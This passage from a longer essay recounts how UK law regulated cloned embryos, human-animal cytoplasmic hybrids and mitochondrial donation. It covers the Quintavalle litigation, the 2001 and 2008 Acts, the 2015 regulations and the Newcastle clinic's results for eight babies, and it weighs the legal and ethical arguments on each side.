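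The regulations did not mention cell nuclear replacement, because ministers believed that the Act already allowed the Authority to license it. Some lawyers disagreed. Baroness Knight of Collingtree, a Conservative opponent of embryo research, later named people who had warned that the law did not cover cloned embryos. They included a former Attorney General, a former chairman of the Bar and Andrew Grubb, a law professor who was a member of the Authority (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60*, 2001).

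### The Pro-Life Alliance's challenge

Bruno Quintavalle brought a case against the Health Secretary on behalf of the Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group opposed to cloning and to research that destroys embryos. He relied on two provisions of the Act. One was section 1(1), which defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cell nuclear replacement involves no fertilisation, so he argued that a cloned embryo was outside the Act and the Authority had no power over it.

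His alternative argument was that the Act prohibited the technique outright. Section 3(3)(d) said that no licence could authorise replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from elsewhere. *Never mind the law on cloning*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the Progress campaign of the 1980s, explains that Parliament had meant this to outlaw cloning, but the method that later worked starts from an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. When embryologists put a whole cell into the egg, a practice that Pattinson and Kind stress, the provision fits even less well, because no nucleus has been taken from anything.

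If the first argument succeeded, anyone in Britain would be able to clone human embryos without a licence, which was the opposite of what the Alliance wanted. It was gambling that Parliament would then have to legislate and would ban cloning for any purpose.

On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane accepted the first argument and rejected the second. Both sides agreed that the product of cell nuclear replacement is naturally called an embryo, at least from the two-cell stage. The judge thought the government had a "powerful case", but he chose the Act's literal meaning over its general purpose. His decision left the Authority with no power over cloned embryos, whether they were intended for research or for pregnancy.

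Ministers worried most that someone would use a cloned embryo to start a pregnancy. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, had announced plans to clone babies, and there was talk of his coming to Britain to do it, as spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001) recounts with some scorn. The government introduced a bill in the Lords on 22 November. Three days later an American company, Advanced Cell Technology, said it had cloned human embryos. The Lords took the bill through all its stages on 26 November, the Commons passed it on the 29th, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment.

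The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The offence did not use the word "cloning". Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the health minister, told the Lords that scientists used such terms in different ways and that the field was changing quickly. The wording also dealt with the High Court's decision, since an embryo made by fertilisation needed a licence under the 1990 Act and nobody could now place any other kind in a woman.

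Baroness Knight complained that the bill did not stop anyone from making cloned embryos, exporting them or placing them in an animal. She doubted that it covered an embryo made by fusing a human cell with an animal's egg, since no court had decided whether such an embryo was human. Hunt conceded that the bill was narrow and said that the government would legislate again if it lost its appeal. Another peer proposed an amendment, recorded in Hansard, to prevent Britain from becoming a production centre for cloned embryos in the meantime. Lord Winston objected that the amendment would stop research as well.

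The Alliance won in court, but Parliament responded only with the ban that almost everyone already supported. For about nine weeks, British law did not control the making of cloned embryos for research. There is no sign that anyone tried to make one in that time. This is unsurprising, since few laboratories could have attempted the work and those that could wanted to stay on good terms with the Authority.

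### How the Law Lords read the Act

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 18 January 2002 in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, and five Law Lords unanimously upheld the reversal on 13 March 2003 in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had passed the 1990 Act to protect live human embryos outside the body. In his reading, the words "where fertilisation is complete" specified when protection began, and Parliament had not chosen them to exclude embryos made without fertilisation. He pointed out that courts had often applied old words to new inventions, and gave the example of a judge who had held that a tape recording was a "document".

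The same section supports the reading about timing. It provided that fertilisation was not complete until a two-cell zygote appeared, which is a rule about timing, and it separately covered eggs still being fertilised. It is also hard to see why Parliament would require a licence for every experiment on a fertilised embryo but none for the same experiment on a clone. The weakness of the ruling is that, in ordinary English, nobody would call a clone an embryo in which fertilisation is complete.

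Opponents also disputed Bingham's assumption that in 1990 Parliament did not know an embryo could exist without fertilisation. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* replied that the Warnock report had mentioned nuclear replacement and that scientists had already cloned mammals by 1990. The opponents were right about the mammals. In 1986 the embryologist Steen Willadsen had cloned sheep by fusing cells from early embryos with eggs whose nuclei had been removed. This weakens Bingham's assumption, but it does not show that Parliament considered human embryos made in this way and decided to leave them unregulated. Section 3(3)(d) suggests that members who thought about cloning wanted to forbid it.

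A more general objection is that judges come close to making law when they treat a statute as if Parliament had worded it differently. *Applying Laws Across Time*, an article on statutory interpretation, distinguishes this from giving words a strained meaning. Treating a statute this way deprives people of fair notice, and because court rulings also apply to past events, it can penalise people who relied on the text. A scientist who cloned an embryo in December 2001, trusting the High Court, would on the Law Lords' reading have committed a crime punishable by two years in prison. Parliament could have avoided that by changing the definition for the future only.

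The ruling restored the position that the Authority had taken after Dolly, but two years of litigation had shown that this position depended on the courts. A regulator can bring a new technique under control quickly by announcing that its existing powers are enough, but it keeps that control only while the courts agree. The ban on reproductive cloning was secure after December 2001 because it was in a statute. Regulation of research on cloned embryos still depended on how judges read the reference to completed fertilisation, until the 2008 Act removed it.

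### The cloning licences

On 11 August 2004 the Authority issued Britain's first licence for cell nuclear replacement in human eggs. The licence, which lasted a year, went to a team in Newcastle led by Alison Murdoch and Miodrag Stojkovic. Early in 2005 the Authority licensed a second project, by Christopher Shaw of King's College London and Ian Wilmut of the Roslin Institute, who had led the work on Dolly the sheep. They hoped to study motor neurone disease in nerve cells grown from cloned embryos.

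In May 2005 the Newcastle team announced that it had cloned a human embryo. It had started with 36 eggs from 11 women. Three of the resulting embryos lived for three days, and one reached the blastocyst stage at five days. The team had used nuclei from embryonic stem cells, which are easier to reset than nuclei from adult cells, so the experiment did not show that the method would work with a patient's cells. Nobody derived stem cells from the blastocyst. The result advanced the technique but was still far from the treatments that supporters of the 2001 regulations had talked about.

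This looked worse at the time than it was, because in the same week Hwang Woo-suk's laboratory in Seoul claimed to have made 11 lines of stem cells matched to patients, using 185 eggs. Investigators found within months that the laboratory had invented the results. It had used more than 2,000 eggs without producing any such line.

The shortage of eggs was the main constraint. A donor takes hormones for weeks and then has a minor operation, with a small risk of serious illness and no benefit to her health. In 2006 the Authority let the Newcastle team offer cheaper IVF to women who gave some of their eggs to research. This eased the shortage slightly but raised the objection that poorer patients would feel pressured to take part.

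The technique eventually worked elsewhere. A team in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells Can Produce Somatic Cell Nuclear* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a refinement by a Korean-led group, which made stem cells from frozen eggs and frozen cord blood. The cells had a tissue type that should match more patients than usual. British law had allowed such work for years, but researchers could not get the eggs or the knowledge they needed through a licence.

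### Human cells in animal eggs

Some British researchers proposed using the same method with emptied cow or rabbit eggs instead of human ones. The resulting embryo's nuclear DNA is entirely human, and the animal contributes the rest of the egg, including its mitochondria. Mitochondrial DNA contains 37 genes, compared with some 20,000 in the nucleus. Scientists called these embryos cytoplasmic hybrids, after the cytoplasm, the material that surrounds the nucleus.

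The researchers wanted to use animal eggs because cloning wastes so many eggs that there would never be enough human ones. Slaughterhouses could supply cow eggs by the hundred. *Cloned human-animal hybrid embryos*, by Human Genetics Alert, which campaigned against the work, gives the same reason for using animal eggs. The King's team wanted stem cells carrying the genes for diseases of the nervous system, and the Newcastle team wanted to find out how an egg resets an adult nucleus. Neither team planned to put the cells into patients.

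People who thought it wrong to destroy any human embryo also objected to destroying cytoplasmic hybrids, if these counted as human. Others accepted embryo research but felt that mixing human and animal material was wrong. That view is hard to defend for cytoplasmic hybrids, because someone who allows experiments on a wholly human embryo for 14 days needs to explain why 37 animal genes make the experiment worse. A stronger objection is that allowing these hybrids would make it easier to permit other mixtures, including embryos with one human parent and one animal parent.

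The 1990 Act did not address putting a human body cell into an animal egg, which nobody had yet discussed. It prohibited mixing human and animal eggs and sperm, apart from a test of male fertility that used hamster eggs. The government asked the public about hybrids during a 2005 review of the Act, which received 535 responses. The Department of Health described the responses as broadly opposed to hybrids. In December 2006 the public health minister, Caroline Flint, published proposals to ban the creation of hybrid embryos but let ministers allow some later through regulations.

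King's College London and Newcastle University had each applied to the Authority on 7 November, a month before the government announced that it intended to prohibit the research they proposed.

### Was it a human embryo?

The Authority could license the projects only if they would produce live human embryos. The Quintavalle ruling helped the Authority. The Law Lords had said that an embryo's nature matters more than how it was made, so an embryo made from a cow's egg could count as human.

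The *Fifth Report* of the MPs' Select Committee on Science and Technology, published in spring 2007, records how the Authority reached its view. The Authority's scientific advisers concluded in April 2006 that a cytoplasmic hybrid should be classed as human because it would have a complete human genome. Its ethics and law committee agreed in May, as did an outside panel of scientists in November.

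As a second test, the Authority said it would treat such embryos as human unless someone could clearly prove that they could never be viable. This test came from Lord Millett's remark in the Quintavalle case that a human embryo has the normal potential to become a foetus and eventually a human being. The scientists the Authority consulted could not agree on whether cytoplasmic hybrids had that potential.

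The MPs thought the viability test was circular, because the only way to find out whether an embryo could develop into a baby was to place it in a woman, which the law forbade. The test also gave the wrong result for embryos that failed it, because embryos with no prospect of becoming a person would then be free of all regulation. That criticism seems right. A regulator can't use a test that nobody can lawfully carry out, and the complete human genome was a simpler ground for the decision.

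On 10 January 2007 the Authority concluded that it was "probable" that cytoplasmic hybrids came within its powers. It postponed the applications until it had consulted the public, instead of sending them to a licence committee as it normally would have. Its lawyers had warned that an unfair process could lead to judicial review.

The MPs supported the decision on jurisdiction but criticised the delay. Professor Shaw told the committee, "we cannot start". The MPs did not see how a public consultation could answer a legal question, and they thought it short-sighted to have started so late, since scientists had been discussing the work since early 2006. Angela McNab, the Authority's chief executive, replied that the Authority did not have the resources to develop a full policy on every technique that might emerge.

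### The consultation and the licences

The consultation lasted three months and combined opinion polls, public meetings and longer sessions in which people heard evidence and questioned scientists. On 5 September 2007, HFEA (2007) announced that there was "no fundamental reason to prevent cytoplasmic hybrid research", but that each team would still have to pass the ordinary tests for a research licence. The Authority declined to decide on other kinds of hybrid, because scientists did not want to make them and could not say what they would be for.

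People disagreed about what the consultation had found. The Authority described opinion as finely divided, with most people opposed unless the work was tightly regulated and likely to bring medical advances. BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter critical of the research, acknowledged that 61% were in favour when told that hybrids would help scientists understand diseases, but pointed out that 22% had never heard that such embryos were possible and only 32% were unconcerned about what scientists might do next. Questions that mention a hoped-for benefit but not the chance of failure tend to attract support, so the 61% is better evidence that people would accept the work under certain conditions than that they wanted it.

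On 17 January 2008 the Authority announced one-year licences for both projects. Stephen Minger led the King's project and Lyle Armstrong led the one at Newcastle. On 1 April the Newcastle team said it had made embryos from human cells and cow eggs, and that the embryos had survived for up to three days. It made the announcement before other scientists had reviewed the results. In the summer the Authority licensed a third team, at the University of Warwick, to use pig eggs.

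### Whose decision was it?

Critics said that the Authority had made policy that belonged to Parliament, and a good deal of evidence supports the charge. Flint told the MPs that the 1990 Act could not determine the matter because hybrids had not been part of the discussion. The Authority had been asking for new legislation since 2002, and in 2005 it had told ministers that researchers should be allowed to create hybrid embryos. It was therefore deciding whether it could allow something it had already recommended. It granted the licences while a bill on the subject was going through Parliament, and could have waited a few months for the result.

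The MPs on the committee agreed that Parliament should settle the general question, but thought the Authority had a duty to decide the two applications before it under the law as it stood. Refusing to decide would also have been a policy, because anyone could make cytoplasmic hybrids without a licence if they were outside the Act, and if they were inside it, the Authority would have been denying applicants a decision because ministers hoped to change the law. The Progress Educational Trust published a comment that went further, arguing that the Authority had a legal mandate to regulate without consulting the public.

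The reply is convincing on jurisdiction but less so on timing. The applicants had already waited 14 months, and the benefit of having Parliament's agreement would have far outweighed the harm of waiting until the summer. However, the licences were short, and Parliament could stop anything they permitted. Two groups, Comment on Reproductive Ethics and the Christian Legal Centre, asked the High Court to quash the licences. A judge refused to let the case proceed in late 2008, after Parliament had dealt with the question itself.

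### The votes of May 2008

The government had changed its mind about the proposed ban during 2007, after scientists and patients' charities campaigned against it and the committee of MPs opposed it. A draft bill in May would have let the Authority license cytoplasmic hybrids but not true hybrids, which are made by combining human and animal eggs and sperm. The final bill, which ministers introduced in November, allowed the Authority to license both. BioEdge noted that the Authority's consultation pamphlet had barely mentioned true hybrids. The public had therefore discussed the version that scientists wanted, while Parliament was being asked to permit a wider class that nobody had yet found a use for. This gives some support to the argument that one permission leads to another.

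On 19 May 2008 the Commons voted on two amendments to restrict animal-human embryos. Party leaders allowed a free vote, and three Catholic members of the Cabinet supported a ban. Edward Leigh, a Conservative, moved an amendment to ban the creation of any embryo combining human and animal material. It failed by 336 votes to 176. A narrower amendment to ban only true hybrids failed by 286 to 223. The smaller majority on true hybrids suggests that a fair number of members accepted the scientists' case for cytoplasmic hybrids but would not permit true hybrids without a reason.

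The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 received royal assent on 13 November. It amended the 1990 Act to define five classes of human admixed embryo.

| Class | What it is |
|---|---|
| Cytoplasmic hybrid | An embryo made by putting a human nucleus or cell into an animal egg or cell in place of its nucleus |
| True hybrid | An embryo made from a human egg and animal sperm, or the reverse |
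| Transgenic human embryo | A human embryo to which somebody has added animal DNA |
| Chimera | A human embryo to which somebody has added animal cells |
| Any other mixture | An embryo with both human and animal DNA in which the animal DNA does not predominate |

The last class was a precaution against another surprise, since it can cover mixtures that nobody has yet devised. The licence requirement and the ban on transfer apply to all five classes. The 1990 Act does not cover embryos in which animal DNA predominates, even if they contain human cells.

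The 2008 Act also dealt with the dispute over cloning. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* explains that the definition now says an embryo is a live human embryo, excluding admixed embryos, and leaves the word "embryo" to its ordinary meaning. Parliament repealed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* with effect from 1 October 2009, replacing it with a ban on placing anything except a permitted embryo in a woman.

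### The end of the projects

None of the three teams produced stem cells from an animal egg. In January 2009 it emerged that the public research councils had turned down applications to fund the work. Minger wondered publicly whether some of the scientists who reviewed the applications had objected to the work on moral grounds. The councils said that the proposals had lost to better ones. Outsiders cannot fully check either account, but by then there were good scientific reasons to prefer other projects.

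The main one was a new way of making stem cells without eggs or embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto had turned adult mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells by switching on four genes. In November 2007 his group and another in Wisconsin reported doing the same with human cells. A scientist could now take skin from a patient with motor neurone disease and grow nerve cells with the patient's own genes, as the King's team had hoped to do with cow eggs. Wilmut had just announced that he was giving up cloning in favour of this approach.

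Opponents quickly cited the news. On 19 November 2007 Lord Alton told the Lords that weekend headlines were declaring the end of the need for human embryos (speech reprinted in Alton 2010, *Key Speeches by David Alton during the passage of the Human Fertilisation*). Supporters of the bill answered that the new cells were untested, that the method used viruses and a gene linked to cancer, and that it would be foolish to abandon any line of research so early. Their caution was reasonable in 2007, but Alton's side soon proved right about hybrids. In February 2009 an American team reported that cow, rabbit and mouse eggs failed to reset human nuclei properly, which made it unlikely that hybrid embryos could ever have yielded useful stem cells.

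Minger left King's for a job in industry, and the leader of the Warwick project moved to Australia. By the time the new rules on admixed embryos came into force in October 2009, the three projects had stopped or were winding up. The projects ran out of money, so the Authority never had to decide whether reprogrammed adult cells had made them unnecessary.

Parliament spent much of two years debating whether to permit animal-human embryos, but scientists hardly used the permission. The case is therefore poor evidence about restraint. Researchers stopped because they had no funds and a better method was available, not because the Authority held them back. If Leigh's amendment had passed, laboratories would probably have stopped using animal eggs at about the same time, and that would now look like proof that the ban had worked.

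## Mitochondrial donation, from research licence to births

While the work on animal-human embryos came to nothing, the Newcastle centre took mitochondrial donation from the laboratory to the birth of children. The treatment allows a woman with faulty mitochondria to have a baby with her own nuclear DNA and a donor's healthy mitochondria. Scientists needed only a research licence to develop the technique, but the law forbade them to place the resulting embryos in a woman until Parliament made an exception in 2015. Even then, a clinic needed a treatment licence and separate approval for each patient.

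### Faulty mitochondria

A fault in mitochondrial DNA can deprive a cell of energy, so it does the most harm in organs that use the most energy, such as the brain, heart, muscles and eyes. Some of the resulting diseases kill in infancy, and none can be cured. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one baby in 5,000 has a mitochondrial DNA disease.

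Every cell contains many copies of mitochondrial DNA. In some women all the copies have the fault, and their children inherit only faulty copies, though not all of those children become ill. Other women have a mixture of faulty and healthy copies, and the proportion of faulty ones varies widely among their eggs. Children with a higher proportion of faulty copies generally have worse disease.

Doctors can help many women in the second group by testing embryos. They remove one cell from each embryo on the third day, measure the proportion of faulty copies, and transfer an embryo in which it is low. The Newcastle clinic prefers embryos below 30%. Testing cannot help a woman whose copies are all faulty, because all the copies in her embryos will be faulty too. Before mitochondrial donation, she could use another woman's egg, adopt, remain childless or risk having an affected child.

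### Two ways to move the chromosomes

Newcastle uses pronuclear transfer, which moves the parents' chromosomes just after fertilisation. Hyslop and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Embryologists usually freeze the patient's eggs until fresh eggs from a donor are ready.
2. They inject sperm into both sets of eggs, normally from the patient's partner.
3. Between 8 and 13 hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, small sacs that hold the mother's and the father's chromosomes. The embryologists remove both pronuclei from the donor's fertilised egg.
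4. They take the two pronuclei out of the patient's fertilised egg, each with a little of the surrounding cytoplasm, and place them under the outer shell of the donor's egg.
5. Brief contact with a fusion agent made from the envelope of a virus joins the pieces together.
6. The embryo grows for five or six days, and a doctor then transfers it to the patient or freezes it for later.

Maternal spindle transfer achieves the same result before fertilisation. In a ripe egg, the chromosomes are attached to a structure called the spindle. An embryologist moves the spindle and chromosomes from the patient's egg into a donor egg whose own have been removed, then adds sperm. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*, a 2026 review, notes that the method has produced healthy offspring in other primates, with no ill effects in long-term follow-up.

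Pronuclear transfer uses up a fertilised donor egg at every attempt, so people who object to destroying embryos have a reason to prefer spindle transfer. But *Preclinical models of mitochondrial dysfunction*, another review, describes spindle transfer as harder and less effective. Both methods also carry over some of the patient's mitochondria. This is a particular problem for pronuclear transfer, because mitochondria cluster around the pronuclei. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA* reports that careful work keeps the average carry-over below 2%.

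### A research licence on appeal

The Newcastle team, whose leaders included the neurologist Doug Turnbull and the embryologist Mary Herbert, applied to the Authority for a research licence to try pronuclear transfer in human embryos. A licence committee refused because the 1990 Act then barred research licences from authorising any change to the genetic structure of a cell in an embryo, and the committee thought the project would make such a change. The team appealed, and in September 2005 the Authority's appeals committee decided that the prohibition did not cover the technique and granted the licence.

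The Act supports either reading. Pronuclear transfer does not alter the sequence of any gene, but it gives an embryo a combination of nuclear and mitochondrial DNA that neither egg had. Research went ahead because members of the Authority interpreted an old phrase in its favour, as judges had done for cloning.

The licence let the team make the embryos and study them within the 14-day limit, but it did not let them try to start a pregnancy, however well the experiments went. At first they worked on abnormally fertilised eggs, which clinics would otherwise have thrown away.

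### From the 2008 Act to the votes of 2015

The 2008 Act drew that line more clearly by allowing only permitted embryos to be placed in a woman. But it also let ministers make regulations, with the approval of both Houses, under which an egg or embryo could count as permitted after a process designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease. Parliament thus agreed in principle to a treatment that did not yet exist, but would have to vote again before it could be used.

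In 2011 the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, asked the Authority to have a panel of experts examine the safety of the techniques. The panel reported that year and again in 2013 and 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the methods were unsafe, but it listed experiments that scientists should do before anyone treated a patient. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a separate inquiry and concluded in 2012 that families could ethically use the techniques if research showed them to be acceptably safe and effective.

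The Authority consulted the public in 2012 through surveys, workshops and an open questionnaire, and reported general support. In 2014 the Department of Health invited comments on draft regulations, and most respondents were opposed. The two results are compatible because a survey samples the whole public, while people choose whether to answer a government consultation, and organised opponents have more reason to respond than people who mildly approve.

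The department accepted that the change made by mitochondrial donation would pass down the generations but said that this was not "genetic modification", a term it reserved for changes to nuclear DNA. Lord Winston, who supported the treatment, thought that it plainly was. The department's definition made it easier to present the regulations as an exception. The definition had little other justification, because a donor's mitochondrial genes are just as heritable as nuclear ones when the child is a girl.

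On 3 February 2015, after a 90-minute debate, the Commons approved the regulations on a free vote by 382 to 128. In the Lords, Lord Deben, a former Conservative minister, wanted a joint committee of both Houses to examine the safety and legality of the plan first. The Lords rejected the delay by 280 votes to 48 on 24 February and approved the regulations. They came into force on 29 October.

Opponents complained, correctly, that members were voting before scientists had finished the experiments the panel wanted. But the regulations did not oblige the Authority to license anyone. Parliament had decided that the treatment was acceptable if it was safe enough, and left the Authority to judge when it met that standard.

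### One clinic and one woman at a time

The Authority waited more than a year before approving clinical use. The Newcastle team published its experiments on normally fertilised eggs in June 2016. On 30 November the expert panel recommended cautious use in patients for whom the alternatives were unsuitable, and the Authority agreed on 15 December. The Academy of Medical Sciences welcomed the decision in *Mitochondrial donation approved for clinical practice*, particularly the plan to review each case individually. In March 2017 the Authority granted Newcastle the first treatment licence for mitochondrial donation, which was still the only one when Progress Educational Trust reported on the programme in 2023. By then babies had been born after similar procedures in several other countries. The first was born to parents who had gone to Mexico for treatment by a US-based team.

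Newcastle's licence does not allow it to decide whom to treat. Under the 2015 regulations, the Authority must find, for each named woman, a particular risk that her eggs have faulty mitochondrial DNA and a significant risk that a person with that fault would develop serious disease. The Statutory Approvals Committee makes these decisions. According to HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025*, the committee meets monthly, and its papers include expert peer review and a statement from Genetic Alliance, a patients' charity, about life with the condition.

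Enoch Powell's bill would have imposed a similar check on every IVF patient. This kind of check has proved workable for mitochondrial donation, a treatment that only a few dozen women want.

The committee has rarely, if ever, disagreed with the clinic. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that it approved all 32 applications it had decided, with four pending. Unlike the figures for research licences, the paper's figures also cover what happened before the applications. Doctors had referred 196 women to the Newcastle service, and only 70 went on to have any treatment. Some were too ill for IVF or had too few eggs, some became pregnant naturally, and many decided against treatment or put it off. The clinic offered embryo testing to 36 of the 70. Most of the selection therefore happened at the clinic. A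 clinic that expects the Authority to examine each case has a reason to select carefully, but a record with no refusals cannot show how much the Authority's own review adds.

### The eight babies

The two *New England Journal of Medicine* papers of July 2025 gave the first full account of the programme. Of the 32 women with approval, 25 had eggs collected for the procedure and 22 went as far as fertilisation. Three of the 22 had no normally fertilised eggs, and embryologists carried out pronuclear transfer for the other 19. When the papers were written, seven women had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and an eighth woman was pregnant.

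Attempts to replace the pronuclei succeeded 127 times out of 160, but only 20% of embryo transfers led to a pregnancy confirmed by ultrasound at seven weeks, compared with 39% in the 39 women who had embryo testing instead. The patients' eggs also fertilised less often than the donors' eggs, possibly because of the freezing or the mitochondrial fault itself. Hyslop and colleagues suggest that spindle transfer might avoid any effect of the fault on fertilisation, since the sperm would enter a healthy egg.

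Twenty-five donors gave the programme 736 eggs over 38 collections, or 92 eggs for each baby born so far. Each collection carries the same risks for the donor as in cloning research, but here someone else may have a child as a result.

The babies' blood and urine at birth contained the following proportions of faulty mitochondrial DNA.

| Babies | Disease in the mother's family | Blood | Urine |
|---|---|---|---|
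| One boy | Severe heart disease | 16% | 20% |
| One girl | Blindness | 12% | 13% |
| One girl | Fatal heart disease | 5% | 9% |
| Three boys and two girls | Blindness (four babies), fatal heart disease (one) | Undetectable by the standard test | Undetectable in three, not measured in the twins |

The standard test misses faulty mitochondrial DNA below about 3%. A more sensitive test found less than 0.2% in the three babies the team tested with it. Most of the mothers had only faulty copies, or nearly so, and would have passed on far more without the donation. All eight babies were below the level at which doctors expect disease.

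All the babies were healthy at birth, and five had no medical problems afterwards. One had a urinary infection. At seven months, another developed a form of epilepsy that caused brief jerking movements and stopped without treatment three months later. The most serious case was a girl with an abnormal heart rhythm and high levels of fat in her blood, whose mother had developed an extreme form of the same blood condition in pregnancy. A change of diet cured the girl's blood condition, and drugs controlled her heart rhythm.

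The Progress Educational Trust reported in *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* that these problems did not appear to be related to the donation. McFarland and colleagues are more cautious. They note that the girl's heart problem is not a known effect of her mother's mitochondrial fault, and that IVF and the mother's condition both raise the risk of heart defects, but they also say that it is hard to establish the cause of any one child's illness. With only eight children and no untreated group for comparison, a moderate increase in heart problems could not be detected.

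### Will the faulty DNA come back?

The team had tested 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment and found that faulty copies made up at most 3.9% of their mitochondrial DNA, but three of the eight babies had more than that. The embryologists had also estimated by eye how much cytoplasm they moved with each pair of pronuclei, and the two babies with the highest levels did not come from transfers that moved an unusually large amount. The proportion in those babies therefore probably rose after the transfer, though the team could not establish why. The patient's mitochondrial DNA may copy itself faster than the donor's, or the few faulty copies may happen to end up in the cells that form the body.

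Scientists had seen this before and call it reversion. In about a fifth of the stem cell lines that laboratories have grown from such embryos, the patient's mitochondrial DNA completely replaced the donor's. In a Greek study of spindle transfer for infertility, one of six babies had inherited between 40% and 60% of its mitochondrial DNA from its mother. This did the child no harm, because the mother's mitochondria were healthy. A similar rise in a Newcastle baby might cause mitochondrial disease.

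Drabiak (2025), in *We don't know if the babies born from mitochondrial replacement therapy*, argues that the children could still develop mitochondrial disease. *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025), on a stem cell blog, adds that the proportion of faulty mitochondrial DNA may rise as the children grow, even in those who seemed clear at birth. But in the only later measurement in the papers, the girl with 5% faulty copies in her blood at birth had none detectable there at 18 months. This result comes from one child, and doctors can sample blood and urine but not the heart or brain, where the proportion may differ.

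Mixing two kinds of mitochondrial DNA may also be a risk in itself. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu Xia, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about an investigation by *Nature*, describes mice with such a mixture that looked healthy at birth but developed heart disease, high blood pressure and muscle wasting as adults. Hyslop and colleagues cite mouse studies that found harm and others that found benefits. They reply that people of different ancestries often have children together, which puts the mother's mitochondria alongside unfamiliar nuclear genes, with no sign of ill effects. This answers the worry about a mismatch between the nucleus and the mitochondria, but not the worry about two kinds of mitochondria in one cell, which ordinary reproduction seldom produces.

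The clinic could avoid the highest levels by testing embryos before transfer, but Hyslop and colleagues say that British regulation does not permit this for embryos made by pronuclear transfer. Testing would require taking at least one cell from the embryo and would miss any later rise. But now that the main known risk has appeared in three babies, a rule that stops doctors from measuring it is hard to defend.

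Healthed's *Babies born with DNA from three people hailed as breakthrough* points out that the Newcastle team now describes mitochondrial donation as a way to reduce the risk of disease, not to prevent it. The 2008 Act requires a process "designed to prevent" serious disease, so the treatment remains lawful even if it sometimes fails. But members of Parliament who voted in 2015 had mostly heard it described as prevention, and patients who now apply should be told that it reduces risk.

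### Daughters and descendants

Normally only women pass on mitochondria, so the four girls may pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children, but the four boys almost certainly will not. Two of the girls were born with measurable levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA. The proportion can vary widely among one woman's eggs, so a girl with 12% could one day have some eggs with much more and others with none.

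In 2016 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended that the first trials transfer only male embryos. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so this would confine any mistake to one generation. Britain did not adopt that limit. Selecting male embryos would have required doctors to remove cells from the embryos, and would have denied some couples a transfer because their healthiest embryo was female.

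Some opponents object to any inherited change because descendants cannot consent to it. But nobody consents to the genes they are born with, and without donation the girls would have inherited their mothers' faulty mitochondria, which they could also have passed on. The objection is stronger against a change whose effects nobody can foresee. An affected daughter will at least be able to ask for embryo testing before she has children, if her parents have told her how she was conceived.

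### Who needs the treatment?

A woman can avoid passing on mitochondrial disease altogether by using a donor's egg. The one advantage of mitochondrial donation over this is that the child has her chromosomes. The Lancaster University biologist David Clancy describes the benefit this way in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on the use of mitochondrial donation*. EuroFertile's *First Clinical Outcomes from Mitochondrial Donation* relays an argument from *Nature* that, for women who would otherwise have used a donor's egg, "this is actually a risk-increasing technology". That follows if we compare a child at small risk of disease with a child at none, but not for a woman who would have refused a donor's egg and conceived with her own despite the risk.

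The Authority says that the families it approves for treatment have no other option, which is accurate only if the aim is a child genetically related to both parents. Supporters of the treatment think the wish for such a child deserves weight, as it already receives in IVF, while critics doubt that it justifies a new risk to the child. Parliament sided with the supporters, and the Authority has no power to reopen the question for each patient.

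The papers suggest that Newcastle offered the treatment only to women for whom embryo testing would probably not have worked. After removing the pronuclei, the team examined 67 fertilised eggs from ten patients who had a mixture of healthy and faulty copies of mitochondrial DNA. Seven of the ten women had no egg below the 30% cut-off.

Some patients may not have faced the kind of disease that dominated the 2015 debates, when members heard about parents who had lost several children. Five of the eight babies came from families with Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which causes sudden loss of central vision, usually in young adults. Many carriers never develop it. None of the treated women with either of the two most common faults that can cause severe disease of the brain and muscles became pregnant. Blindness is serious, and the regulations require only a significant risk. But the lower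 the risk to an untreated child, the safer the treatment has to be to justify using it.

Demand for mitochondrial donation has been lower than some people expected. EuroFertile repeats a comparison between eight births in seven years and a projection of 150 a year. The figure of 150 appears to come from a 2015 estimate of all births in Britain to women who might pass on mitochondrial disease, most of whom would never have chosen IVF. The estimate was an upper limit rather than a forecast, so the low number of births is a poor argument against the programme. With so few births, however, evidence about safety will accumulate slowly.

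### Slow results and voluntary follow-up

The public learned of the first births from *The Guardian* in 2023. In response to the newspaper's freedom of information request, the Authority confirmed that fewer than five children had been born by that April. Science Chronicle's *U.K. sees success in mitochondrial replacement therapy* (2025) reports that the Authority withheld further details because they might identify the children. In May 2023, the Authority wrote in *Mitochondrial donation treatment* that it had approved 32 patients and that Newcastle hoped to publish "shortly", but the papers appeared 26 months later.

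The fear of identifying a child was reasonable when there was one clinic and a handful of births, and doctors also wanted to avoid drawing broad conclusions from two or three babies. But the Authority could still have published the numbers of women treated, embryos transferred and pregnancies, which reveal nothing about any particular child.

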